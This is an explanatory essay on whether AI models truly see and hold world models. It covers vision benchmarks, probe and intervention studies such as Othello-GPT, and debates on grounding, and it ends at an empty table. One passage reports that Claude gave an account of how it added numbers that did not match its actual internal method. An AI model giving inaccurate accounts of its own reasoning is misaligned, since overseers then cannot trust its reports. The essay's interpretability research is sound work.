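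The comparison somewhat favours people, because anyone who has seen one five-legged dog will look for others, while the models processed each picture separately. When the researchers first gave GPT-4.1 an example and a warning that the next animal was unusual, its accuracy rose from 10% to 61%. With the same help, o4-mini's accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8%, and some of its replies expressed doubt that the examples were labelled correctly.

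Newer models still had trouble with scenes that defy expectation in September 2026. The Chinese outlet Huxiu published a drawing-and-guessing game, *1350张图后 GPT-6 Astra险胜* (2026), in which models drew words as simple graphics for other models to guess. Scores on ordinary words ranged from 70 to 87, but no model scored above 34 on unexpected scenes, and most guesses about a mouse chasing a cat were wrong. Because models also made the drawings, some may have mistakenly shown the mouse running away from the cat.

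### Children, adults and models

*BabyVision*, a benchmark from January 2026, consists of puzzles like those in children's activity books. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) took the puzzle types from textbooks for children under 12 and from tests of visual development. The 388 questions involve spotting the odd one out, following a tangled line, counting stacked blocks or continuing a pattern. They require little language and almost no knowledge.

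Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered every question and averaged 94.1%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 49.7%, GPT-5.2 34.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 14.2%. The adults got all the block-counting questions right, and no model got more than about a fifth of them.

The comparison with children is much rougher. Groups of 20 children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12, all from one school population, took a short 20-question version of the test. Most models scored below the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat the three-year-olds but was about 20 percentage points behind the six-year-olds. That gap is about four questions, so the result is too imprecise to give a model a mental age.

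Scores have since risen a great deal, at least for models that can run code. The *Kimi K3* card gives 85.7% for Kimi K3, 88.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 90.5% for Claude Fable 5, all with access to Python. That puts Fable 5 about 14 questions short of the adult average. The puzzles have been public since January, so some of the improvement may come from practice on them or on similar ones.

*ResVision* (November 2026) tested four models, including Kimi K3, with and without a method that resizes pictures and lets the model inspect enlarged parts while keeping their surroundings in view. The models averaged about 44% without the method and 72% with it, which suggests that models may have improved much less without such help.

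| Kind of puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview (January) | Four models (November) | Same four with ResVision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine differences | 92.3% | 46.2% | 42.3% | 78.1% |
| Patterns | 97.8% | 53.9% | 64.1% | 90.4% |
| Space and depth | 94.7% | 53.7% | 39.7% | 68.1% |
| Following lines | 94.6% | 43.4% | 40.0% | 50.7% |

### From photographs to floor plans

Models have caught up with people on one demanding spatial task. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, a model has to draw a flat's floor plan from about 20 photographs of the interior. It does this for 50 flats in a row and can keep notes between flats. The score measures how well the plan shows which rooms connect, with 0 for a random plan and 1 for a perfect one.

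Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scores 0.586, the same as people. Gemini 4 Argon is next with 0.544, and every other model, including GPT-6 Astra, scores lower. The human score is far from perfect, so this task, unlike counting legs, is hard for people too. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026), a September comparison of six leading models, found a similar split. All six matched or beat the human score on mathematical problems with pictures but fell behind it on purely visual puzzles.

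### Finding where the fact gets lost

A wrong answer doesn't show whether the encoder missed the fact or the language model failed to use it. Researchers can investigate this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to read one particular fact from a network's internal activity. If a probe can tell from the encoder's vectors whether two circles touch, the encoder must have kept some information about whether they do.

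Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained probes on the encoders of two small open models. The probes were at least 99.47% accurate on the circles and the crossing lines, so for these drawings the difficulty lay somewhere after the encoder.

Vo and colleagues traced information about the number of legs through an entire model, a small version of LLaVA-OneVision. They trained probes at three points in the model to distinguish four-legged from five-legged mammals, and compared the probes' results with the model's own answers. As a control, they repeated the test with plain drawings of four or five rectangles.

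| Where the fact is read | Legs | Rectangles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probe on the encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Probe after the projection layer | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Probe on the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. For animals, the model almost always answered "four". Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides what the encoder detected. If so, the override happens very late, because a probe could still recover the number of legs from the last layer.

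However, the image generator made the five-legged animals by editing four-legged ones, so the probes may partly have learned to recognise edited pictures. This can't explain why the probes did even better on the rectangles. The model itself got only 65.5% of the rectangles right, even though nobody has firm expectations about how many rectangles a drawing contains. It was evidently bad at turning visual information into a count, and expectation made this worse.

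A probe's task is also easier than the model's. The researchers trained the probe on thousands of labelled pictures to make a single distinction, while the model has to find the same information among everything else in the picture. Both probe studies used small models, and the results may differ in large ones.

A model that has to point at each leg it counts can't simply recall that dogs have four. Moondream-2B, with only 2 billion weights, lists the position of every leg it finds and gives the length of the list as its answer. It was right about 74% of the animals with an extra leg. Molmo-72B was right 49% of the time overall and 90% of the time when it pointed, although the test left it to the model whether to point.

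### Resolution, training data or words

Vo and colleagues showed the models each picture at three sizes, and tripling the width raised accuracy across their seven subjects by only about three points. This small gain doesn't rule out poor resolution as a cause of the leg errors, because enlarging a whole picture does much less for a bird's thin legs than enlarging the legs themselves.

*BaseRSI* (2026) gave a model an enlarged view of a three-legged bird's legs, so that they took up 280 image tokens instead of 16. The model then answered "three" in every run. A larger view did not correct the same model's count of the stripes on a four-striped Adidas-style shoe. In one run, its reasoning text included the fact that Adidas usually has three stripes, followed by the count "1, 2, 3". The model began to lean towards four with the paper's full method, which included an instruction to count what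 was visible and ignore the typical number. The bird's legs were probably too small for the model to make out, while the stripes were large enough but the model relied on its expectation of three. A similar instruction raised accuracy by less than two points in Vo and colleagues' study, so such instructions don't solve the problem in general.

A shortage of suitable training pictures better explains some other failures, such as misreading clocks. Advertisements usually show a watch at about ten past ten, so a model may see thousands of clocks but few different times. In *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time*, Fu, González and colleagues (2025) think this is probably why GPT-4.1 struggled with analogue clocks. They examined whether further training would fix the problem. Models were making progress, but the skill did not fully carry over to different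 kinds of clock.

Chen and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on 1,400 puzzles similar to BabyVision's, and its score on the test rose only from 13.1% to 17.9%. It got no better at following lines. The model was small and had little training, so the result doesn't show what a large company could achieve with millions of puzzles.

Chen and colleagues favour a third explanation, which they call the *verbalization bottleneck*. They argue that models translate pictures into language before reasoning about them, and so lose whatever words can't express, such as the exact curve of an edge. In one puzzle, tangled lines led from a cup, a newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. A person would follow a line with a finger. Gemini 3 Pro Preview instead described a line as curving down and forming "the outermost path on the left side", then switched lines at a crossing and mixed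 up two of the bins.

This describes the model's reasoning text well but is less convincing as an account of the whole model. The language model receives vectors, which can carry details that no caption would include, and the probes recovered such details from its last layer.

If words were the main obstacle, models that answer by drawing should do better. Chen and colleagues tested this by giving three image generators 280 of the puzzles and asking them to mark the solution on the picture. The best, Google's NanoBanana-Pro, solved 18.3%. All three scored zero on mazes and on tracing a line from one end to the other, where drawing should help most. The results give little support to the idea that words are the main obstacle, but they don't refute it, because these generators may have been weaker at reasoning than the models that answered in words.

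The ResVision results suggest that models fail different puzzles for different reasons. Better views of the picture raised scores on fine differences by 36 points, so much of that failure was due to lost detail. They raised scores on following lines by only 11 points. A sharper picture only partly helps with that task, because the model also has to keep track of the line through one crossing after another.

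### What zooming and code repair

Early models often didn't use the tools they had for inspecting pictures. In Vo and colleagues' study, o4-mini could crop and enlarge pictures with Python code, but it did so for only 30% of the questions. It was right 52% of the time when it used the tools, compared with 25% overall. The tools may not explain the whole difference, because o4-mini may have used them on questions it found easier. For the animals with an extra leg, it was right only 8% of the time even with the tools.

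Later models use tools much more effectively, as the scores near 90% on BabyVision suggest. But besides enlarging a picture, a model can use Python to follow a line pixel by pixel or compare two shapes exactly, and the score then measures programming as well as seeing. This matters if the score is used as evidence about perception, though it makes little difference to a user who only wants the right answer.

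Inspecting a picture more closely doesn't always help. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models code and image tools for 161 tasks about scientific pictures. Gemini 4 Carbon did best, solving 103 tasks (64%) in all three attempts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Sonnet used its tools 3.6 times as often as Sol.

Some tests from 2026 still show a very large gap. In July, *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) introduced *ActiveVision*, a set of 85 questions that require a viewer to look around a picture repeatedly, for instance to count the separate connected pieces in it. Three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5, the best of the six models tested, got nine of the 85 questions right. Claude Fable 5, which had scored 90.5% on BabyVision with Python, got three. The test is small, and OpenAI and Google have released stronger models since.

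Other mistakes may have little to do with lost detail. *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)*, published by the AI company Elorian in October 2026, gives examples from a new benchmark. In one, models had to say whether two more books would fit in a long row of law books with gaps between them. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all wrongly said on each of three attempts that there was too little space. They also said that the chains on a plough were slack, though the horses were pulling them tight.

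Elorian chose these examples to make a point, and at least one is debatable. Elorian counts "the lower-left side" as a wrong answer for a traveller who entered a painting from the bottom edge. The bookshelf example is harder to dismiss, because a person looking at the shelf can imagine pushing the books along.

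## World models inside networks

A person who imagines pushing books along a shelf is using a world model. AI models may misjudge the shelf because they lack a world model. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (2026) defends this explanation, arguing that text is only indirect evidence of a situation and that a system can learn to predict text without keeping track of the situation. The paper also reports a small planning experiment, but cautions that the results don't support a general claim about language models.

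A network could also have a partial world model. Suppose Anna, Ben and Carl drive taxis in the same city. Anna has a complete and consistent map of it in her head. Ben's mental map shows the main roads correctly but has gaps and mistakes elsewhere. Carl has no map, only thousands of rules of thumb, such as "for the station, turn left at the bank". On everyday trips all three take the same routes, so their passengers can't tell the difference. If the police close a road, Anna will find another way, Ben probably will, and Carl may get lost.

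### A network that learned Othello

The best-known evidence that a network can build a world model comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move has to trap at least one opposing disc in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A person has to know the position and current colour of every disc to work out which moves are legal.

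In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as E3 and F4, with no description of the board, the two players or the rules. After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, down from 93% before.

Memorising games can't explain this. The researchers trained another version on data that left out every game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves, and its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

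### Reading the board with a probe

Li and colleagues used probes, which are small classifiers, to find out whether Othello-GPT represented the board. At each layer, the network's activity after a move is a row of 512 numbers. The researchers recorded these rows at many points in many games, along with the true positions of the discs. They used most of the records to train a probe to predict from the 512 numbers whether a given square was black, white or empty, and tested it on the rest.

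At the best layer, the probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a version of the network with random weights. This comparison is needed because even an untrained network passes on some information about the moves it receives.

A successful probe can still mislead. The moves determine the board, so if the network stores only a record of the moves, a powerful probe might work out the board on its own. Li and colleagues' probe was a small neural network, which could do some of this work. A linear probe they tried, which could only add up the 512 numbers with fixed weights, got at least 20% of the squares wrong.

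The other problem is that a network may contain a fact without using it. Being able to read the fact from the network's internal state therefore doesn't show that the fact affects its output.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) largely solved the first problem. They realised that Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, so it might not represent discs as black and white. They trained a linear probe to tell whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. It was up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for one trained to tell black from white. A linear probe can do very little calculation, so the network must have done nearly all of it.

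### Changing the board from inside

To find out whether a network uses a fact, researchers have to change how the network represents it. In an *intervention*, they alter the network's internal activity while it is running and check whether its output changes as expected.

Li and colleagues altered the network's activity so that the probe showed a change to one square, such as a white disc turning black, while the list of moves stayed the same. Checked against the altered board, the network's new predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves it predicted and legal moves it left out. The average would have been 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. This is evidence that the network was using its internal board to predict moves.

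The method worked just as well on boards that can't arise in a legal game, where the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. These boards couldn't have appeared in Othello-GPT's training data, yet it predicted the right moves for them. Nanda and colleagues later got similar results by simply adding a vector that represented "mine" or "yours" at each layer.

These experiments are strong evidence that Othello-GPT has a world model and uses it. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board, so the result isn't limited to one small network.

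Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of the game, the network often arrived at the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest that it may also use shortcuts that don't need the whole board, since any given empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move as the game goes on. But changing the internal board still changed the predictions late in the game, so the network seems to use both methods.

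### Good directions from an impossible map

A network can also give excellent answers with a very poor world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan, computed routes between them and wrote the routes as compass directions. They then trained networks to predict the next direction. One network learned from the shortest routes, and another from random routes through the streets.

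The shortest-route network did very well on the usual tests. It found the shortest route for 97% of new trips, its next turn was almost always legal, and a probe could read its current location with 91% accuracy.

Legal moves are weak evidence of a world model, though. In a variant of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because the columns are rarely full.

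Vafa and colleagues therefore tested whether the networks treated different routes to the same place as equivalent. If two taxis reach the same corner by different routes and have the same destination, the same directions are possible for both from there. The researchers gave a network both routes and compared the continuations it accepted, meaning those in which it gave every step a probability above 1%. The network failed if it accepted any continuation after one route but not after the other.

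The shortest-route network passed 10% of the time, and the random-walk network passed 50% of the time. The random-walk network almost always told different places apart, so its main error was treating one corner as two different places.

This test is strict, because a network can fail it when a single probability is just above 1% after one route and just below 1% after the other. But the researchers also tried to reconstruct the street map that would fit each network's directions, keeping real streets wherever possible, and the results support the same conclusion. The maps included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. A map reconstructed from correct directions, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much closer to the real one, so the network's mistakes were more than occasional slips.

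The poor map mattered when there were detours. The researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen turn with the legal turn it considered least likely, always leaving a way to the destination. When they did this at 1% of turns, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 66%. At 10% of turns, it fell to 6%.

Even the first of these drops is large. The training routes averaged about 40 turns, so a 1% chance of a detour at each turn would put at least one detour in about a third of them (1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33). The share of valid routes also fell by about a third, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

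The random-walk network did far better, still producing valid routes 97% of the time when random detours replaced half its turns. It had more training data, but quantity probably wasn't the main reason, because a third network, trained on slightly varied shortest routes with ten times as many examples as the shortest-route network, passed the same-place test only 5% of the time. Random routes include places and situations that efficient routes avoid, so a network trained on them has to learn what to do there. Similarly, Othello networks trained on random games had a more consistent model of the game than those trained on championship games.

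Vafa and colleagues also tested ordinary language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues allowed only one seating arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it treated them as equivalent only 21% of the time.

### Orbits without gravity

Physics provides a harder test, because a law of nature should apply to new questions as well as familiar ones. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which made it possible to predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained these orbits with a law of force:

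F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r²

The force F between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses, m₁ and m₂, divided by the square of the distance r between them.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network trained on orbits would learn Newton's mechanics. They trained it on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and it learned to predict the next positions almost perfectly. They then gave it a small number of true forces and trained it to predict the rest. If its orbit predictions depended on something like Newton's mechanics, it should have needed only a few examples to learn this.

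The model's force predictions were poor. The researchers used a program to search for the formula that best described them, and it found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law every time when it was run on predictions from a simple method that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

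*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure to how positions were encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own token. At the start of training, the vectors for two neighbouring intervals were no more alike than those for opposite ends of the solar system. The network had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. This made it very unlikely to find the law of gravity, which depends on the distance between bodies.

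Liu and colleagues entered the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. When the network could use 100 past positions, its activity closely matched the dimensions of the planet's ellipse, as in Kepler's account, but when it could use only two, its activity closely matched the force, as in Newton's. Two positions are enough to show where a planet is and how fast it is moving, which is all you need to apply Newton's law for a given sun.

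The network with the longer history made better predictions, so it had learned a good model of orbits, though not the one physicists prefer. This weakens the conclusion that a network without Newton's law has no world model, but it doesn't show that an ellipse would help with a new problem, such as predicting the path of a rocket. Liu and colleagues also relied on probes and didn't intervene on the network's representation of the force, so they haven't shown that the network used it.

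A network may learn only as much about a situation as its training task requires. In the 2025 study, the researchers trained networks to reconstruct an Othello board. Some networks placed discs wrongly but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. These networks had recovered "enough of" the board to predict the next move. That knowledge can still help with other tasks. Prior training on moves raised one network's accuracy from 75% to 96% at deciding which colour had more discs.

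Vafa and colleagues also gave a small version of the force problem to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompt described a planet orbiting the sun and listed its positions with ten of the force values, but didn't say that the values were forces. Most of the models' estimates for the other positions were poor. A physicist who multiplied each value by the square of the planet's distance from the sun would have got about the same result each time. All three models can surely recite Newton's law of gravitation, so they seem to have known the law but not used it.

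### Sums by rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined how four language models, including two versions of Llama 3, do short sums. They found that the models use a large collection of simple rules, which the paper calls a "bag of heuristics", rather than a stored table of answers or a circuit that adds digit by digit and carries.

In Llama 3, one neuron responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each neuron makes certain answers slightly more likely. For 226 − 68, many of them make 158 more likely, and together they are usually enough to make it the model's answer.

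The researchers tested this account by switching off the neurons for one kind of rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points on sums where the rule applied, and by less on other sums. The model tended to make errors when the rules together gave the right answer too little support. However, Llama 3 reads each number up to 1,000 as a single token, and a model that reads one digit at a time might be more likely to learn to carry.

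Nikankin and colleagues mention that other researchers have found many such rules in a network that predicts Othello moves. Small rules about neighbouring squares could together produce an accurate picture of the whole board, so the contrast between a world model and a bag of heuristics is less sharp than it seems.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger commercial model, also adds in an unusual way. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how it adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates that the sum is near 92, while another computes from the final digits, 6 and 9, that the sum ends in 5. The network combines the two results to get 95.

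When researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers think Claude learned to explain sums from explanations people had written, and learned to do them by a separate process. Asking a model how it solved a problem is therefore not a reliable way to find out whether it used a world model.

The rule about 6 and 9 also worked outside explicit sums. It was active when Claude predicted the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the answer, 1995, is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced the rule with one for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. A collection of heuristics can therefore be more flexible than Carl's directions to the station.

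Claude also combined facts in a way that looks more like using a world model. To complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it first activated a representation of Texas, then answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, it answered "Sacramento".

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and chose their examples from the successes. Even for short prompts, the method captures only a fraction of the computation, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). The examples show that these mechanisms exist, but not how common they are.

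Some networks also plan ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that the chess program Leela Chess Zero represents good future moves and relies on them in some positions. Like the language models in these studies, Leela is a transformer, a network built around attention.

### From small networks to the largest models

The small networks show that learning to predict a sequence can produce a world model, but that excellent predictions don't guarantee a consistent one. They can't show how often either happens in a leading language model. The taxi network learned only from compass directions, while a language model learns from guidebooks, descriptions of streets and physics textbooks. A language model can also write down how a situation changes, as GPT-6 Astra did in its game notes, so it doesn't have to track everything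 internally. But Othello has a few fixed rules, unlike everyday life, so success in a small world may not extend to everyday situations.

*Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) found that small language models can track the people and things in a story better than human readers. But *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a 2026 survey, describes a test in which leading models had to work out the results of several physical actions in a row. The models scored close to chance, while people were highly accurate.

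The difficulty of tracking a situation also depends on how it changes. The last "open" or "close" command is enough to tell whether a door is open, but if each press of a button turns a light on or off, missing one press reverses the answer. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reported that leading models did well on simpler kinds of change, even in long sequences. On harder kinds, their accuracy fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. This weakness matters less when a model can run programs, because a few lines of code could track the light perfectly.

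Models also depend on structure that someone else has built. *World Agent* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on keeping a simulated world running as events unfolded. Scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure from the world. Every model was worst at checking which events had caused which.

The general claim that models have no world model is therefore wrong. Ben's patchy map is a better comparison, with many of Carl's rules of thumb probably filling the gaps. It is harder to say whether this explains a particular everyday failure. In the car wash experiment, needing the car lowered the preference for walking by roughly the same amount at every distance. We would expect this if separate rules each added a little to the score, but other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

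Researchers could get better evidence by intervening on an open-weight model that recommends walking to the car wash. They could look for a representation of where the car will be when its owner arrives. If it encoded "at home" and changing it to "at the car wash" altered the advice, the model would have been using a wrong picture of the situation. If the representation was already correct, or changing it made no difference, the fault would be in how the model chose its answer.

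## Whether words alone can carry meaning

Othello-GPT chooses moves using an internal representation of the board, but it was trained only on lists of moves. If someone invented a game about planting red and white tulips that produced exactly the same lists, training on them would produce the same network. Nothing inside the network would show whether its "board" represented Othello discs or tulips. A language model trained on text may likewise represent how "hamburger" is related to "bun" and "restaurant" without representing what any of these words refers to.

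This is the problem of grounding, and experts disagree about how serious it is. In a 2022 survey, about half of researchers in language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). The argument that it couldn't has four steps:

1. A computer program responds to the form of symbols, such as their shape, and not to their meaning.
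2. Responding to form, however skilfully, is not enough for understanding.
3. Understanding also takes some contact with what the words are about.
4. Language models have no such contact.

### The Chinese room

The two claims about form come from the philosopher John Searle. His *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to programs by Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, a reader can infer that he didn't, and Schank's programs could answer questions of this kind. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI held that the programs literally understood the stories.

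Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a locked room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in more Chinese writing, and he follows the rules to choose which characters to pass back, identifying them only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the papers contain stories and questions, but his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer running such a program would do, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

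Searle believed that some machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines. But he thought brains can think because of their biology, not because they run the right program.

One objection is that a program is only form until it runs, when it becomes a physical process with physical effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* recounts a parody of Searle by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which recipes are only form, form can't make anything crumbly, and so nobody can make a crumbly cake by following a recipe. Searle could answer that the heat of the oven matters to a cake, whereas a program can run on any machine, even one made of water pipes.

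Language models also differ from Schank's programs, whose symbols were arbitrary labels. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that a language model's vectors are not arbitrary, because words that people use in similar contexts get similar vectors. But these similarities still come from patterns among words, so the question of what the words are about now applies to the vectors.

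The most common objection to the Chinese room is that Searle is only one part of it, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper may understand Chinese. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't know which word meant "hamburger".

A better version of the objection is that running the program might create a second mind. The philosopher David Cole suggests asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers won't describe Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone other than Searle, so his own ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that no one there understands it. Searle thought the idea of a second mind absurd because, by some description, even a stomach processes information, and nobody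 thinks stomachs understand anything. Cole's point shows that Searle hasn't ruled out a second mind, though it doesn't show that one exists.

Our intuitions about the room may also be poor evidence. A model that uses 100 billion weights to produce a token does about 200 billion additions and multiplications. A person who did one every second, without a break, would take more than 6,000 years to produce that token. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compared Searle to someone who waves a magnet in a dark room, sees no light and concludes that light can't be an electromagnetic wave. The magnet does make waves, but their frequency is far too low for anyone to see.

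### A dictionary in an unknown language

The psychologist Stevan Harnad argued in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990) that responding to form isn't enough, and that understanding also requires a connection to the world through the senses. If you had to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, each definition would lead you to more characters you couldn't read, and looking those up would lead to still more.

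Codebreakers have managed something like this with ancient languages, but they already spoke a language and knew about the kind of world the writers lived in. Harnad thought the task would be impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, and he thought a program that has only symbols is in that position.

A person can understand some words without having experienced what they refer to. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a definition. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) treats a dictionary as a network and examines how many words a reader must already know to learn the rest from definitions.

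Harnad proposed that people acquire the basic words by learning which features of what they see, hear and touch distinguish, say, a horse from a donkey. He also suggested that neural networks would be good at learning such features. Today's vision encoders do roughly this, so his theory is more compatible with modern AI than his dictionary example suggests. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) still denied that a text-only chatbot had solved the problem, arguing that ChatGPT lacks direct grounding in the senses and in action, and that learning meanings from words depends on such grounding.

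The main alternative is that a word gets its meaning from its role among other words and ideas. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (Piantadosi and Hill, 2022) defends this view, which philosophers call conceptual role theory. People can't see or touch justice, a prime number or a quark, so they learn such concepts largely through their relations to other concepts, and text contains many of those relations. On this view, we have to examine how a model's internal states relate to each other to tell whether it has meanings, because knowing that it learned from text isn't enough.

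This works well for "prime number" but less well for "left". The science writer Martin Gardner asked how we could explain the word to a distant civilisation using only text. We could write that left is the side of the body where the human heart beats, or the opposite of the hand that most people write with, but that wouldn't help aliens who had never met a human. In 1957 physicists reported that certain radioactive decays favour one direction over the other, so we could now describe an experiment that would show the aliens which side we call left. They would have to carry it out, so they would still need contact with the world as well as our words.

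Contact with the world therefore seems to matter more for some words than for others. Relations among words may supply nearly everything there is to know about prime numbers and a good deal about hamburgers, but not quite enough about left and right.

### The octopus on the cable

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the argument to language models with a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two people on separate desert islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A brilliant octopus that has never seen the islands taps the cable. It learns to predict the messages so well that it can pass for one of the islanders, so it cuts the cable and answers the other.

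Small talk goes well. Then a bear attacks the islander, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning.

This prediction about behaviour has not held up well. Any leading chatbot can now give sensible advice about bears and sticks, because its training text includes survival guides as well as small talk. But an octopus that had read every survival guide still wouldn't have seen a bear, so the question of whether words alone can carry meaning remains. Piantadosi and Hill answer that the story assumes, rather than proves, that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for.

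Another answer is that the octopus's words do refer to things, because it got them from people whose words did. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen defend this idea in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). In their example, Lucy has picked up the name of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, but she has never met him and her only belief about him is false. She can still use "Peano" to refer to him, because she learned the name from a community that uses it for him. A language model's training text comes from the same community.

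*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that Lucy has intentions, which a model may lack. According to the philosopher Saul Kripke, whose work Mandelkern and Linzen build on, a speaker who borrows a name has to intend to use it for the same thing as the people she got it from. The dispute then depends on whether a language model can intend anything, which is no easier to settle.

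Even if reference passes from speaker to speaker, that would explain only how a chatbot's sentence about bears can be true or false. The chatbot might still know nothing about bears, just as Lucy refers to Peano while being wrong about him.

Coelho Mollo and Millière offer a third answer. They distinguish five things that people call grounding, including connections to the senses and connections among words, and argue that the problem is about reference. They think training on human feedback can supply it. A bee's dance is about the location of nectar partly because dances that led other bees to nectar helped the hive survive. Similarly, people who know the world prefer answers that fit it, and training strengthens whatever in the model produced those answers. The model's internal states then have a history that involves the world as well as text.

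One weakness of this answer is that people also reward responses that only sound right. Automated tests avoid this problem by checking whether code runs, but they connect a model to computers, not to physical things such as hamburgers. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what reference achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that reference may not be enough for understanding. They claim only that a model's states can be about things, and they take no position on whether the model understands those things.

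The claim that models have no contact with the world was more accurate in 2020 than it is now. Leading models train on pictures, operate computers and receive the results of their actions. Searle argued that a camera and moving limbs wouldn't give a robot understanding, because the camera's signals would reach the man in the room as more meaningless symbols, and he wouldn't know that they came from a camera. The philosopher Jerry Fodor replied that a man shuffling papers may be the wrong kind of link between a robot and the world, which doesn't show that every link would fail.

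Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model's words can refer to things in the world without a body or a camera, and that having both wouldn't guarantee that they do. So people on both sides of the argument doubt that adding pictures would settle it, although Harnad's theory treats the senses as essential.

### How people and models rate words

Psychologists can measure meaning indirectly, by comparing what people and models associate with a word. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) used two large collections of human word ratings. In one, 829 people had rated words for qualities such as pleasantness, size and how easy they are to picture. In the other, 3,500 people had rated how much they experience what a word refers to through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, and through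 movements of five parts of the body. About 4,442 words appear in both.

The researchers gave the same tasks to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. At first, the models tended to reply that they had no body, so the researchers changed the question from how much "you" experience a flower by smelling it to how much "human beings" do.

They then compared each model with individual people. The table counts a model as matching people on a feature unless there was good evidence that the model agreed with a person less than another person did.

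| Kind of feature | Example for "flower" | Matches, all four models | Matches, GPT-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
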